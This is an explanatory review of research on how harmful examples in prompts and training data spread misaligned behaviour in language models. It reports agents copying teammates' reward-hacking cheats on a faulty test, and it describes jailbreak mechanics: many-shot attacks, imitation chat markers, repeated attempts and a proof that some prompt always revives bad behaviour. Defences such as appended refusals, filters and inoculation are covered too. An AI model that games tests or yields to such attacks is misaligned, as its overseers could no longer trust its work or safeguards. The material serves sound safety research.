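The spread of misaligned behaviour depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. Harmful content was also necessary. With harmful documents, 54.3% of answers to the 35 unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0% when the prompt kept the request to continue but used safe documents of matching length.

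Much of the request's effect could be ordinary obedience. A model that follows an instruction to copy a reckless adviser will be reckless on new subjects too, and Liu and colleagues say their data fit this explanation. The 30-point gap is more surprising because the prompt in that case only implied that the model should continue in the same way.

### Who spoke, and which model is listening

In an application that uses tools, bad text can reach a model as its own earlier replies or as tool output, such as search results. Liu and colleagues built real conversation histories of both kinds from the same answers. They tested each kind on 35 new questions, with and without a request to continue the pattern.

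| Model and subject | Assistant history | With request | Tool output | With request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Without the request, neither history had much effect. With it, Gemini continued the pattern wherever the text came from, while Grok mostly ignored the request when the text came from a tool. The difference in Grok was large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rates for Gemini are probably too low, because a human rater judged all 11 sampled replies that followed a request to be misaligned, and the scoring model had flagged only two of them.

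Several models showed little or no gap. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents, but each test had only 32 replies. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, close to the 10.9% that Grok reached with finance demonstrations. The tests therefore rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect with false beliefs and almost none with finance. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with 128 demonstrations, and most of these models refused or became incoherent.

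Gemini gave misaligned replies about 40% of the time when shown two to eight finance examples, but only 8% of the time when shown 64, and it refused more often. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, more examples make harmful replies more likely. The researchers tested only one set of examples, so the decline may be due to those particular examples or to the length of the prompt. Still, the result suggests that many examples of bad advice can make a model more likely to refuse.

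The findings are fairly reassuring for applications that search a collection of documents and paste the results into a prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection in which half the documents were harmful. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions when the prompt presented the results as evidence. When the prompt instead contained an instruction to follow their example, the figures were 18.8% and 54.5%. A message from the application's developer marking the pasted text as untrusted evidence cut misaligned replies from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105 in each of four tests. The researchers did not try attacks designed to get around that message.

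### What harmless examples teach

Every harmful demonstration shows the model that the assistant answers requests and that it answers harmful ones, while a harmless demonstration shows only that it answers requests. If a model learned mainly that the assistant always answers, ordinary helpful examples would also make it more likely to answer harmful requests.

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses. Perhaps only the total number of answered requests matters, perhaps only the number of harmful ones, or perhaps both kinds count but in different ways. Their finding that harmful responses rose with the harmful share, at a fixed total, already counts against the total-number hypothesis. To separate the other two, they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted the formula

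log odds of answering = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, harmless demonstrations have no effect. The last column of the table uses the formula to show how 32 harmless demonstrations change the odds that a model answers a harmful request.

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
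| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

Harmless examples roughly halved the odds of answering a harmful request in two models, made no clear difference in another and slightly raised the odds in GPT-OSS, which rarely answered such requests. The protection was strong in Llama, which answered 34% of harmful requests with no examples and about 24% after 48 harmless and 16 harmful ones. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce the model's usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant. They found the same pattern when the harmless requests closely imitated the wording of harmful ones, so the models were responding to whether a request was harmful and not just to its style.

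The order of the demonstrations also mattered. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, the three susceptible models answered harmful requests most often when the harmful demonstrations came last. Moving them to the start lowered the rate by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Moving them to the middle lowered it by about as much, so the rate depended on whether harmful demonstrations were close to the final request. A developer therefore can't judge how risky a long conversation is from the number of demonstrations alone.

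OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 32 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of answering a harmful request by about 38%. The effect disappeared after DPO and did not return after the final stage, reinforcement learning. So at first OLMo did partly learn a general lesson about answering requests. DPO seems to have trained it to treat harmful requests separately, perhaps because pairs of good and bad answers make the distinction clearer than good answers alone. This result comes from one family of models and may depend on OLMo's particular training data.

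### Agents that copy a cheat

As agents work, their prompts fill with records of what they and other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether bad conduct in those records spreads. Its 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent. The models' weights were fixed, so anything an agent picked up from another came through its context.

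Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' submitted code. Most entries had a label, "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

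When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the record, the rate rose from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

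The starting point is 44% rather than 7% because the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 single agents cheat without any examples to copy. Some of the cheating in teams therefore happened because the instructions seemed to reward it.

Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) also cheated. This rate is hard to interpret alone because the starting rate varied so much. A cleaner comparison used identical records and added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. With the note, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Rejection may have a limited effect because agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to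 pass a test that honest code can't pass.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The record for the new problem contained no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Most of the effect therefore disappeared once the original conversation was gone, as we would expect of in-context learning.

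Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and submissions were unlabelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents who cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid's agents copied cheats they read in a file, which is a kind of tool output, without being asked to. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tool output had almost no effect without a request to continue the pattern. The usefulness of the examples could explain the difference, since a cheat helped Vaid's agents finish their task, while reckless advice about money doesn't help a model answer a question about loneliness. Vaid's results are strong evidence that agents copy misconduct that helps them finish a task, but we can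 infer little from them about whether a cheating agent would also start lying or giving dangerous advice. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. The ranking of models may also differ in other settings. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

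Framing also matters in training, sometimes with surprising effects. In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train a model on flawed examples instructs it in each training prompt to produce the flaw, then removes that instruction before using the model. Two groups described the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training prompt also told the model to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered in English, still often in capitals. They also tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding a training instruction that described the assistant as malicious sharply reduced the spread to other behaviour in all three cases. The models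 still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

One explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to do. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.1% after an ordinary prompt, and training continues until it reaches 90%. The log odds must rise from −6.9 to 2.2, or by 9.1. If an instruction to misbehave brings the starting probability up to 50%, they need to rise by only 2.2. The training program makes a smaller change to the weights, and there is less to carry over to prompts without the instruction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea as a quantity,

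A = log P(answer | request, instruction) − log P(answer | request),

which measures how far the instruction already accounts for the bad answer. In the example, A is 6.2. The larger it is, the less the new weights have to account for.

This predicts that the instructions that most strongly produce the bad behaviour before training will work best as inoculation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the strength of this effect and how well the instructions worked in four of five cases. Their tasks included code that cheated on tests, flattery of users who were wrong, and abusive replies to online posts. In the fifth case, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but they still worked as inoculation.

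Wichers and colleagues also tried putting a demonstration of cheating in the training prompts instead of an instruction. The demonstration was among the best inoculations, even though it had produced no cheating in Mixtral, one of the models, before training, so the explanation is incomplete. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the flattery task, changing a single verb in the instruction made it much less effective.

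*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the model read the bad answers, the framing and the new question together. An inoculated model sees the framing during training but answers new questions without it. It may behave differently if a later prompt resembles the framing. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts given after training brought the misalignment back, including, oddly, one that told the model it wrote secure code.

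Dubiński and colleagues studied this systematically. They use the term conditional misalignment for when a model behaves well in standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. On three datasets, inoculation removed the misalignment from the standard tests, but it returned when the prompt included the inoculation instruction. It also returned with harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning.

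Dubiński and colleagues also rechecked a result from the original work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had trained a model on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, and it had shown no broad misalignment. In the recheck, GPT-4.1 was significantly misaligned when the test questions included the educational cues. Before this, the result had looked like a close parallel to Liu and colleagues' documents, with an innocent framing making bad content safe.

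Diluting bad data with good data had a similar weakness, because models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most about 2% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% and 31% of the time. In another test, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which a fifth were poisonous fish recipes. It then answered a question about boredom on a road trip normally, but 9% of its answers about boredom on a fishing trip were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not reliably remove such responses.

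Framing can keep bad examples in a prompt from affecting other behaviour for as long as the frame remains there. It also helps in fine-tuning, but less dependably, because it mostly makes the bad behaviour conditional on the frame, and a later user may recreate that condition by accident. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this account. The prompts that revived the most misbehaviour brought the model's activations closest to their state under the inoculation instruction used in training.

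One remedy is to narrow the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under ordinary prompts, so that the model also learns when not to misbehave. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, which they removed before release so that no user could type it. In their main tests, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in models inoculated with clean examples, but at most 8% in models inoculated with the new token.

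The token did not work against flattery or harassment, and with it OLMo also lost some of the good habits in the same data. In two of three models, people with access to the weights could find text that revived part of the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested a similar special token, found that English synonyms of the token often set off misaligned behaviour, as did instructions that negated it. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

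### How surprising is the spread?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data and weaker on less similar questions. Many researchers instead describe it as if the model had acquired an evil character.

Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how closely each test question resembled the training data by comparing the original model's activations for the question with its average activations for the data. They then fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets and scored the answers to 822 questions for evil content. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evil content was −0.73, meaning that answers tended to be worse on questions closer to the training data. In the untuned models it was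 −0.07. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because it is based on averages over groups of questions and on whichever layer of each model gave the best result. For three of the datasets, the closest questions were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. The fourth dataset, insecure code, did not have that problem and showed the same pattern.

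The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. If the examples had led the model to adopt an evil character, its behaviour should not depend so much on format.

The results are also evidence against a single internal mechanism for misalignment. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared almost the same direction in their activations, and that removing it reduced the misbehaviour. Li and colleagues found similar directions only among datasets with similar layouts. In an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.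 A monitor or correction built from one kind of bad data might therefore fail on another, and a correction might even increase misalignment.

This account fits conditional misalignment well. If bad behaviour is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, a request for a Python string should bring it out in a model trained on insecure code, and a prompt about a fishing trip should do so in one trained on poisonous fish recipes. The spread can still do harm, since many ordinary questions are evidently similar enough to the training data to bring out the behaviour.

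Li and colleagues also tested prompts containing eight demonstrations, each an evil answer to a broad question. The pattern did not appear. The average correlation between distance and evil content was +0.43, and it varied widely between models. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment after training differs from a change of character caused by a prompt. But the comparison seems unfair, because they appear to have measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen. A fair test would measure distance from the demonstrations.

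Liu and colleagues' data are a better hint that the two routes differ. With finance demonstrations in the prompt, 28.6% of replies to the unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 30.6% on the full set. In Gemini, at least, the effect of bad examples in a prompt spread to distant subjects almost as easily as to near ones.

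## Can a long-context model be made to resist harmful examples?

Several defences sharply reduce the damage that harmful examples in a prompt can do. Written warnings cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2%, and special training almost eliminated such answers in another model. But researchers have tested these defences on prompts that would fill only a small part of a million-token window, and some theorists argue that training can never make a model fully resistant.

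### Training on short attacks

The obvious defence is to train the model on the attack. Anil and colleagues collected prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, paired each prompt with a harmless reply, and fine-tuned a model on them. They then tested it with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept of the power law rose, so harmful answers were less likely to begin with. But the exponent hardly changed, so further demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely at nearly the same rate.

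They also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model. They replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts containing up to ten demonstrations, and a preference model gave harmful replies low scores. Again the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same. Nor was there much change in the floor K, which would cap the attack's success if it rose.

An attacker with a long context window can offset a higher intercept by adding more demonstrations, or lower it again with another jailbreak. Anil and colleagues therefore doubted that any defence that leaves the exponent unchanged would last.

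The training also had an odd effect on harmless demonstrations, which normally make harmless answers more likely. After enough training, they stopped doing so. The exponent for harmless examples fell to about zero, while the exponent for harmful ones, which the training was meant to lower, stayed high.

This looks like a loss of in-context learning, but the examples may have had nothing new to teach the model. The training set also contained harmless replies to harmless demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues say the model had already learned what such answers look like. A fairer test of whether the training weakened in-context learning would use examples of something new, like the shop's two-sentence answers.

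### A flatter curve in a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result with Llama 3.1 8B by combining fine-tuning with a way of cleaning the input. Chat models receive a conversation with special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. A company hosting a model can delete those markers from user input, so an attacker who wants to insert an invented dialogue has to use imitation markers.

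They trained the model on about 4,000 examples. The attack prompts contained 8 to 65 demonstrations, half with the real markers and half with imitations, and always ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations, plus some puzzles about numbers that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. The table shows how often the model answered inappropriately when the prompt contained 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set of requests), averaged over two AI judges.

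| Test | No defence | Cleaned input only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults to the user | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the exponent as well as the starting point. On three of the four tests, the curve flattened or reversed slightly, so extra demonstrations no longer made bad answers more likely. On the first set of harmful requests, they still did.

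Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the success of this training, where the 2024 training had failed, to the imitation markers in their data. Without the markers, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. But the two experiments also differed in the length of their training prompts.

 

The training prompts in the 2025 study were at least as long as any in its main tests, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on 10 demonstrations and tested on 30. Training may flatten the curve only over the lengths it covers.

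The tests used short prompts. For the first set of harmful requests, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is more than the 8,192-token window they reported for the model, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens. A million-token window would hold about 8,000 demonstrations of the same size.

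Cleaning the input may also work less well on stronger models. In the 2024 experiments, new speaker labels seemed to make the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect their small model resisted partly because it could not interpret unfamiliar markers, which a larger model probably could.

The side effects were mild. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which was not a statistically significant change. It also did as well as the original at working out an unstated rule from up to 64 examples, although the number puzzles in its training data may have helped. The clearest drawback was in long, harmless conversations, where judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the tuned model's 18% to 23%, apparently because the tuned model explained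 less and used fewer lists.

Two of their other attempts show how closely the attack and ordinary learning are connected. They tried adding vectors to the model's activations to mark which words came from the user, but each version was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use of the prompt. They also trained the model to predict the harmful replies inside the attack prompts, hoping it would better distinguish between speakers. This flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

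### Training on long documents

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, built a training set that covers a wider range of dangers. (This project is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Lu and colleagues.) The version described in the paper has 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe response. Some examples pair a harmless long text with a harmful question, while in others part or all of the text is harmful.

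In the tests, models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was usually a safe and relevant response. The table shows how often two models chose that option. Every trained model in the table also received ordinary long-document examples.

| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, a general safety set of short texts | 44.7% | 52.3% |
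| LongSafety questions without their long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Full LongSafety examples | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data can't replace long safety data. The full examples, which include the long texts, worked best, but each model showed more than 60% of the improvement without those texts. Much of the benefit seems to come from including the right kinds of question in the data.

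The training used texts of at most 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B trained on LongSafety alone still improved by 15 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B improved by only 1.4. Scores on general tests mostly held steady or rose. None of those tests measures how often the models refuse harmless requests, so the models may have become more cautious without the tests showing it.

We can't tell from these results whether the training changed the exponent or only the intercept. Finding out would require measuring how the probability of a harmful answer changes as the number of demonstrations grows, and a multiple-choice score on mixed tasks doesn't measure that.

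### Adding text to the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such changes on Claude 2.0, using prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations and requests in the deception category. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the rate of harmful responses from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. They did not measure how the warnings affected responses to ordinary requests, and they said someone should do so before relying on the warnings.

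The refusals came only at the start, with 205 harmful answers between them and the final request, while one of the warnings came at the end. Later work suggests that this difference in position was important, so these results don't establish that example refusals are ineffective while warnings work.

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, appends one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's final question. They tested the example at different positions in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests from HarmBench. The harmful-response rate was 63.5% with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

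That one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful answers suggests that demonstrations don't all count equally. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that harmful demonstrations do the most damage when they are close to the final request. The defender has an advantage here, because whoever runs the model can always control what comes last in the prompt.

The next table shows results for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, along with two measures of usefulness. These are GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and LongBench v2, which tests work with long texts. Each cell shows the score without and with the appended refusal.

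| Model | Harmful responses | GSM8K | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 78.1 → 77.8 | 27.0 → 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 89.8 → 89.5 | 30.0 → 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 93.8 → 93.6 | 54.2 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 92.5 → 92.3 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

The defence barely changed over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama refused 9.0% without the defence and 9.2% with it, and Qwen went from 19.3% to 19.7%. On a second set, OKTest, Llama went from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest to 28.0%, and Llama still answered 25.0% of the harmful requests. The appended refusal added only about 0.05 seconds to each reply.

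The undefended figures are inconsistent. The main comparison is supposed to use 32 demonstrations, but in a separate test that varied the number of demonstrations, undefended Qwen gave harmful responses 22.0% of the time at 32 and reached 39.5% only at 256. The size of the improvement at 32 demonstrations is therefore uncertain. The defended rates are more consistent, staying at or below about 4% for all four models in tests with up to 256 demonstrations.

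A more serious gap is that the main experiments use existing attacks, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker knew a refusal would follow the question and wrote the prompt to counteract it. The usefulness scores also don't separately measure how well the model learns from many harmless demonstrations, so it isn't clear whether the shop's 100 pairs would work as well with an unrelated refusal after them.

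Even a 2% success rate may be too high for the most dangerous requests, because an attacker can try again. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, compares repeated attempts to guessing passwords. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse a particular request every time, but a low average across many requests doesn't rule out that repeated attempts at a dangerous one would succeed.

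### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that checks the main model's input or output. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads the prompt and blocks the request if the danger is clear. Otherwise, it writes a short report on the risks and adds it before the prompt to inform the main model's response.

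The safeguard has a fast version and a slow one. The fast version reads the prompt once and produces a safety label and a list of risk categories. The slow version is an agent that can run several checks, such as breaking a request into its separate aims, until it has enough evidence to decide. Both reduced harmful responses across five kinds of jailbreak and four protected models. The slow version did better when the harmful intent was disguised or spread across a long text, where a quick reading is most likely to miss it. Running it on every request would take a lot of computation.

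Putting the risk report first may be a mistake for very long prompts. Refusals at the start had little effect in the experiments on Claude 2.0 and Llama 3.1, and a risk report might be similarly weak, although a description of the danger could have more effect than example refusals. Repeating the report at the end would be easy to test.

A filter that processes the whole prompt has some of the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, because it also processes the harmful demonstrations. The demonstrations can't directly influence a filter that checks only the model's answer. That filter can still miss a disguised answer, such as one written in a cipher, but an attacker has to get past two systems with different weaknesses.

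Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4, for example, did not rest on the model's behaviour alone.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, there is always some prompt that brings it back.

They give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

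P = w₀·P₋ + (1 − w₀)·P₊.

P₋ is the ill-behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w₀ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model reads anything. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The weight w₀ is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. However much ill-behaved text has gone before, the next ill-behaved sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than d on average, measured in natural log odds.

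Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

L = (1/d) × [ln(1/w₀) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

The prompt consists of text typical of the ill-behaved source. The calculation is the same as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with sentences instead of demonstrations.

Safety training lowers w₀, but the prompt length needed to cause bad behaviour depends on w₀ only through its logarithm. Wolf and colleagues estimated that, for Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, ln(1/w₀) might lie between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives lengths of two to eight sentences. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, the estimated ratio of ln(1/w₀) to d was 3, and the model began to behave badly after about three sentences.

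Those numbers are rough because nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the researchers used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Agreeableness is also much easier to change than a refusal to help with serious crime. Claude 2.0, for instance, withstood five harmful demonstrations.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to three common safeguards, under some further assumptions for the first two.

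| Safeguard | Effect on the prompt an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions before the prompt | Length grows in proportion to the instructions |
| A conversation instead of a single prompt | The model's own good replies count against the attacker, who needs more text |
| Generating n answers and choosing the best | Adds (ln n)/d sentences |

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would add only 1.4 sentences if d were 5. The researchers also conjecture that safety training might raise d while lowering w₀, because their estimate of d was five times smaller for a model without that training. If so, bad behaviour would become rarer but easier to recognise and continue once it appeared.

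According to the paper that presents the theorem, limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, because the required length grows as w₀ shrinks. With a million tokens available, w₀ would have to be extraordinarily small for this to work, unless d were small too.

A better reply is that a model need not be the kind of mixture the theorem assumes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, at random, regardless of its prompt. A thousand harmful answers in the prompt would not change the probability that the next one is harmful. The theorem does not apply to this model, because no fixed share of its behaviour comes from a source that stays bad over arbitrarily long texts. So the theorem shows that making bad behaviour rare is not enough if bad text in the prompt still makes further bad text more likely. It doesn't rule out that developers can weaken this effect,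 which is what a lower exponent would mean.

The theorem also doesn't cover filters that can block an answer. It describes what the model will write, but a filter can keep that text from reaching the user. Choosing the best of several answers is different because the user still receives one of them.

### What a fixed model can compute

A second line of argument concerns whether the right prompt can make a model with fixed weights compute any function. Anwar and colleagues trace this work from a 2023 construction by Wang and colleagues, which needed an unrealistically large model because its weights had to store every possible function in advance. Petrov and colleagues removed that requirement in 2024, but their proof still used weights set by hand.

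Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, dispensed with special weights as well. They proved that a transformer with a single attention layer and random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right prompt. The prompt stores n sample points xᵢ with their values yᵢ, and the network estimates the value at a new point x by

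f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²).

This is a weighted average in which nearby points count most, and h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Attention also computes weighted averages of its inputs. The proof shows how to choose the prompt so that attention produces the required weights in almost any random network.

That answers the objection about hand-made weights but doesn't give an attacker a usable method. The prompts are soft prompts, lists of vectors fed directly into the network. Nobody can type them into a chatbot, because ordinary text is limited to a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review of this field, researchers have yet to explore how well prompting can approximate discrete functions.

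The prompt length required is also a problem. For functions whose slope is bounded, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+m)), where n is the number of points and m is the number of dimensions in which the input can vary. Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many points when m is 1, 64 times as many when m is 10, and about 2,000 times as many when m is 20. Language varies in far more dimensions than that. Anwar and colleagues note that real prompts might be much shorter because the model can use knowledge it already has.

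This last point also limits what the proofs mean for safety. A random network has no learned knowledge, so the prompt has to contain all the information in the answer. Someone who could write such a prompt for a dangerous question would already have the answer. Jailbreaks are worrying because a short prompt can make a trained model reveal knowledge that the attacker lacks, and these theorems do not address how easy that is.

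### Does the weakness come with the ability to learn?

Millière argues that language models are vulnerable to harmful examples because of the same ability to learn from a prompt that makes them useful. On his view, examples in a prompt act like a brief round of fine-tuning, so harmful ones can undo safety training. A developer who blocked this learning would also lose the flexibility that customers pay for. Longer context windows make the problem worse because they leave more room for harmful and useful examples alike.

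The comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning is the weaker part of the argument, because the two differ so much inside real models. But the conclusion depends only on models learning from good and bad examples in the same way, and the similar learning curves for both kinds of examples are decent evidence that they do.

Still, a shared mechanism may respond to some inputs more than others. In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B resisted harmful demonstrations, and preference optimisation seemed to teach OLMo to treat harmful requests separately. Ackerman and Panickssery's tuned Llama model almost stopped giving harmful answers but could still learn a new rule from examples. These results come from fairly short prompts, but they are evidence against the claim that a model must lose its general ability to learn in order to resist harmful examples.

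The trade-off is probably easiest to avoid when the final request is dangerous, because the model can refuse that request and still learn from its examples in every other case. It is harder to avoid when the request is harmless and only the examples are bad, as when demonstrations teach a model to insult people who ask ordinary questions. The model then has to distinguish habits it may copy from those it shouldn't, and a blunt house style is similar to a rude one. Training nearly eliminated the insults in Llama, but the training data included insults, and a developer can't prepare examples of every bad habit that a prompt might teach.

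## What changes when a model updates its weights while it reads?

The defences against harmful prompts mostly assume that a model's weights stay fixed while it reads. In test-time training, the system briefly trains the model on the contents of a request before it answers. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that this can weaken refusals even without a harmful answer to learn from, and that five harmful examples do far more damage as training data than as demonstrations in the prompt.

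### A few training steps before each answer

Suppose a user sends a long document and a question about it. A basic form of test-time training has four steps:

1. The system measures how well the model predicts the text, using the negative log-likelihood of each token given the tokens before it.
2. It takes one or a few gradient steps that lower this number, which turns the weights θ into θ′.
3. The model answers using θ′.
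4. The system restores θ.

The text needs no labels because the model trains by predicting each token from the ones before it. Other versions train on worked examples that the user supplies.

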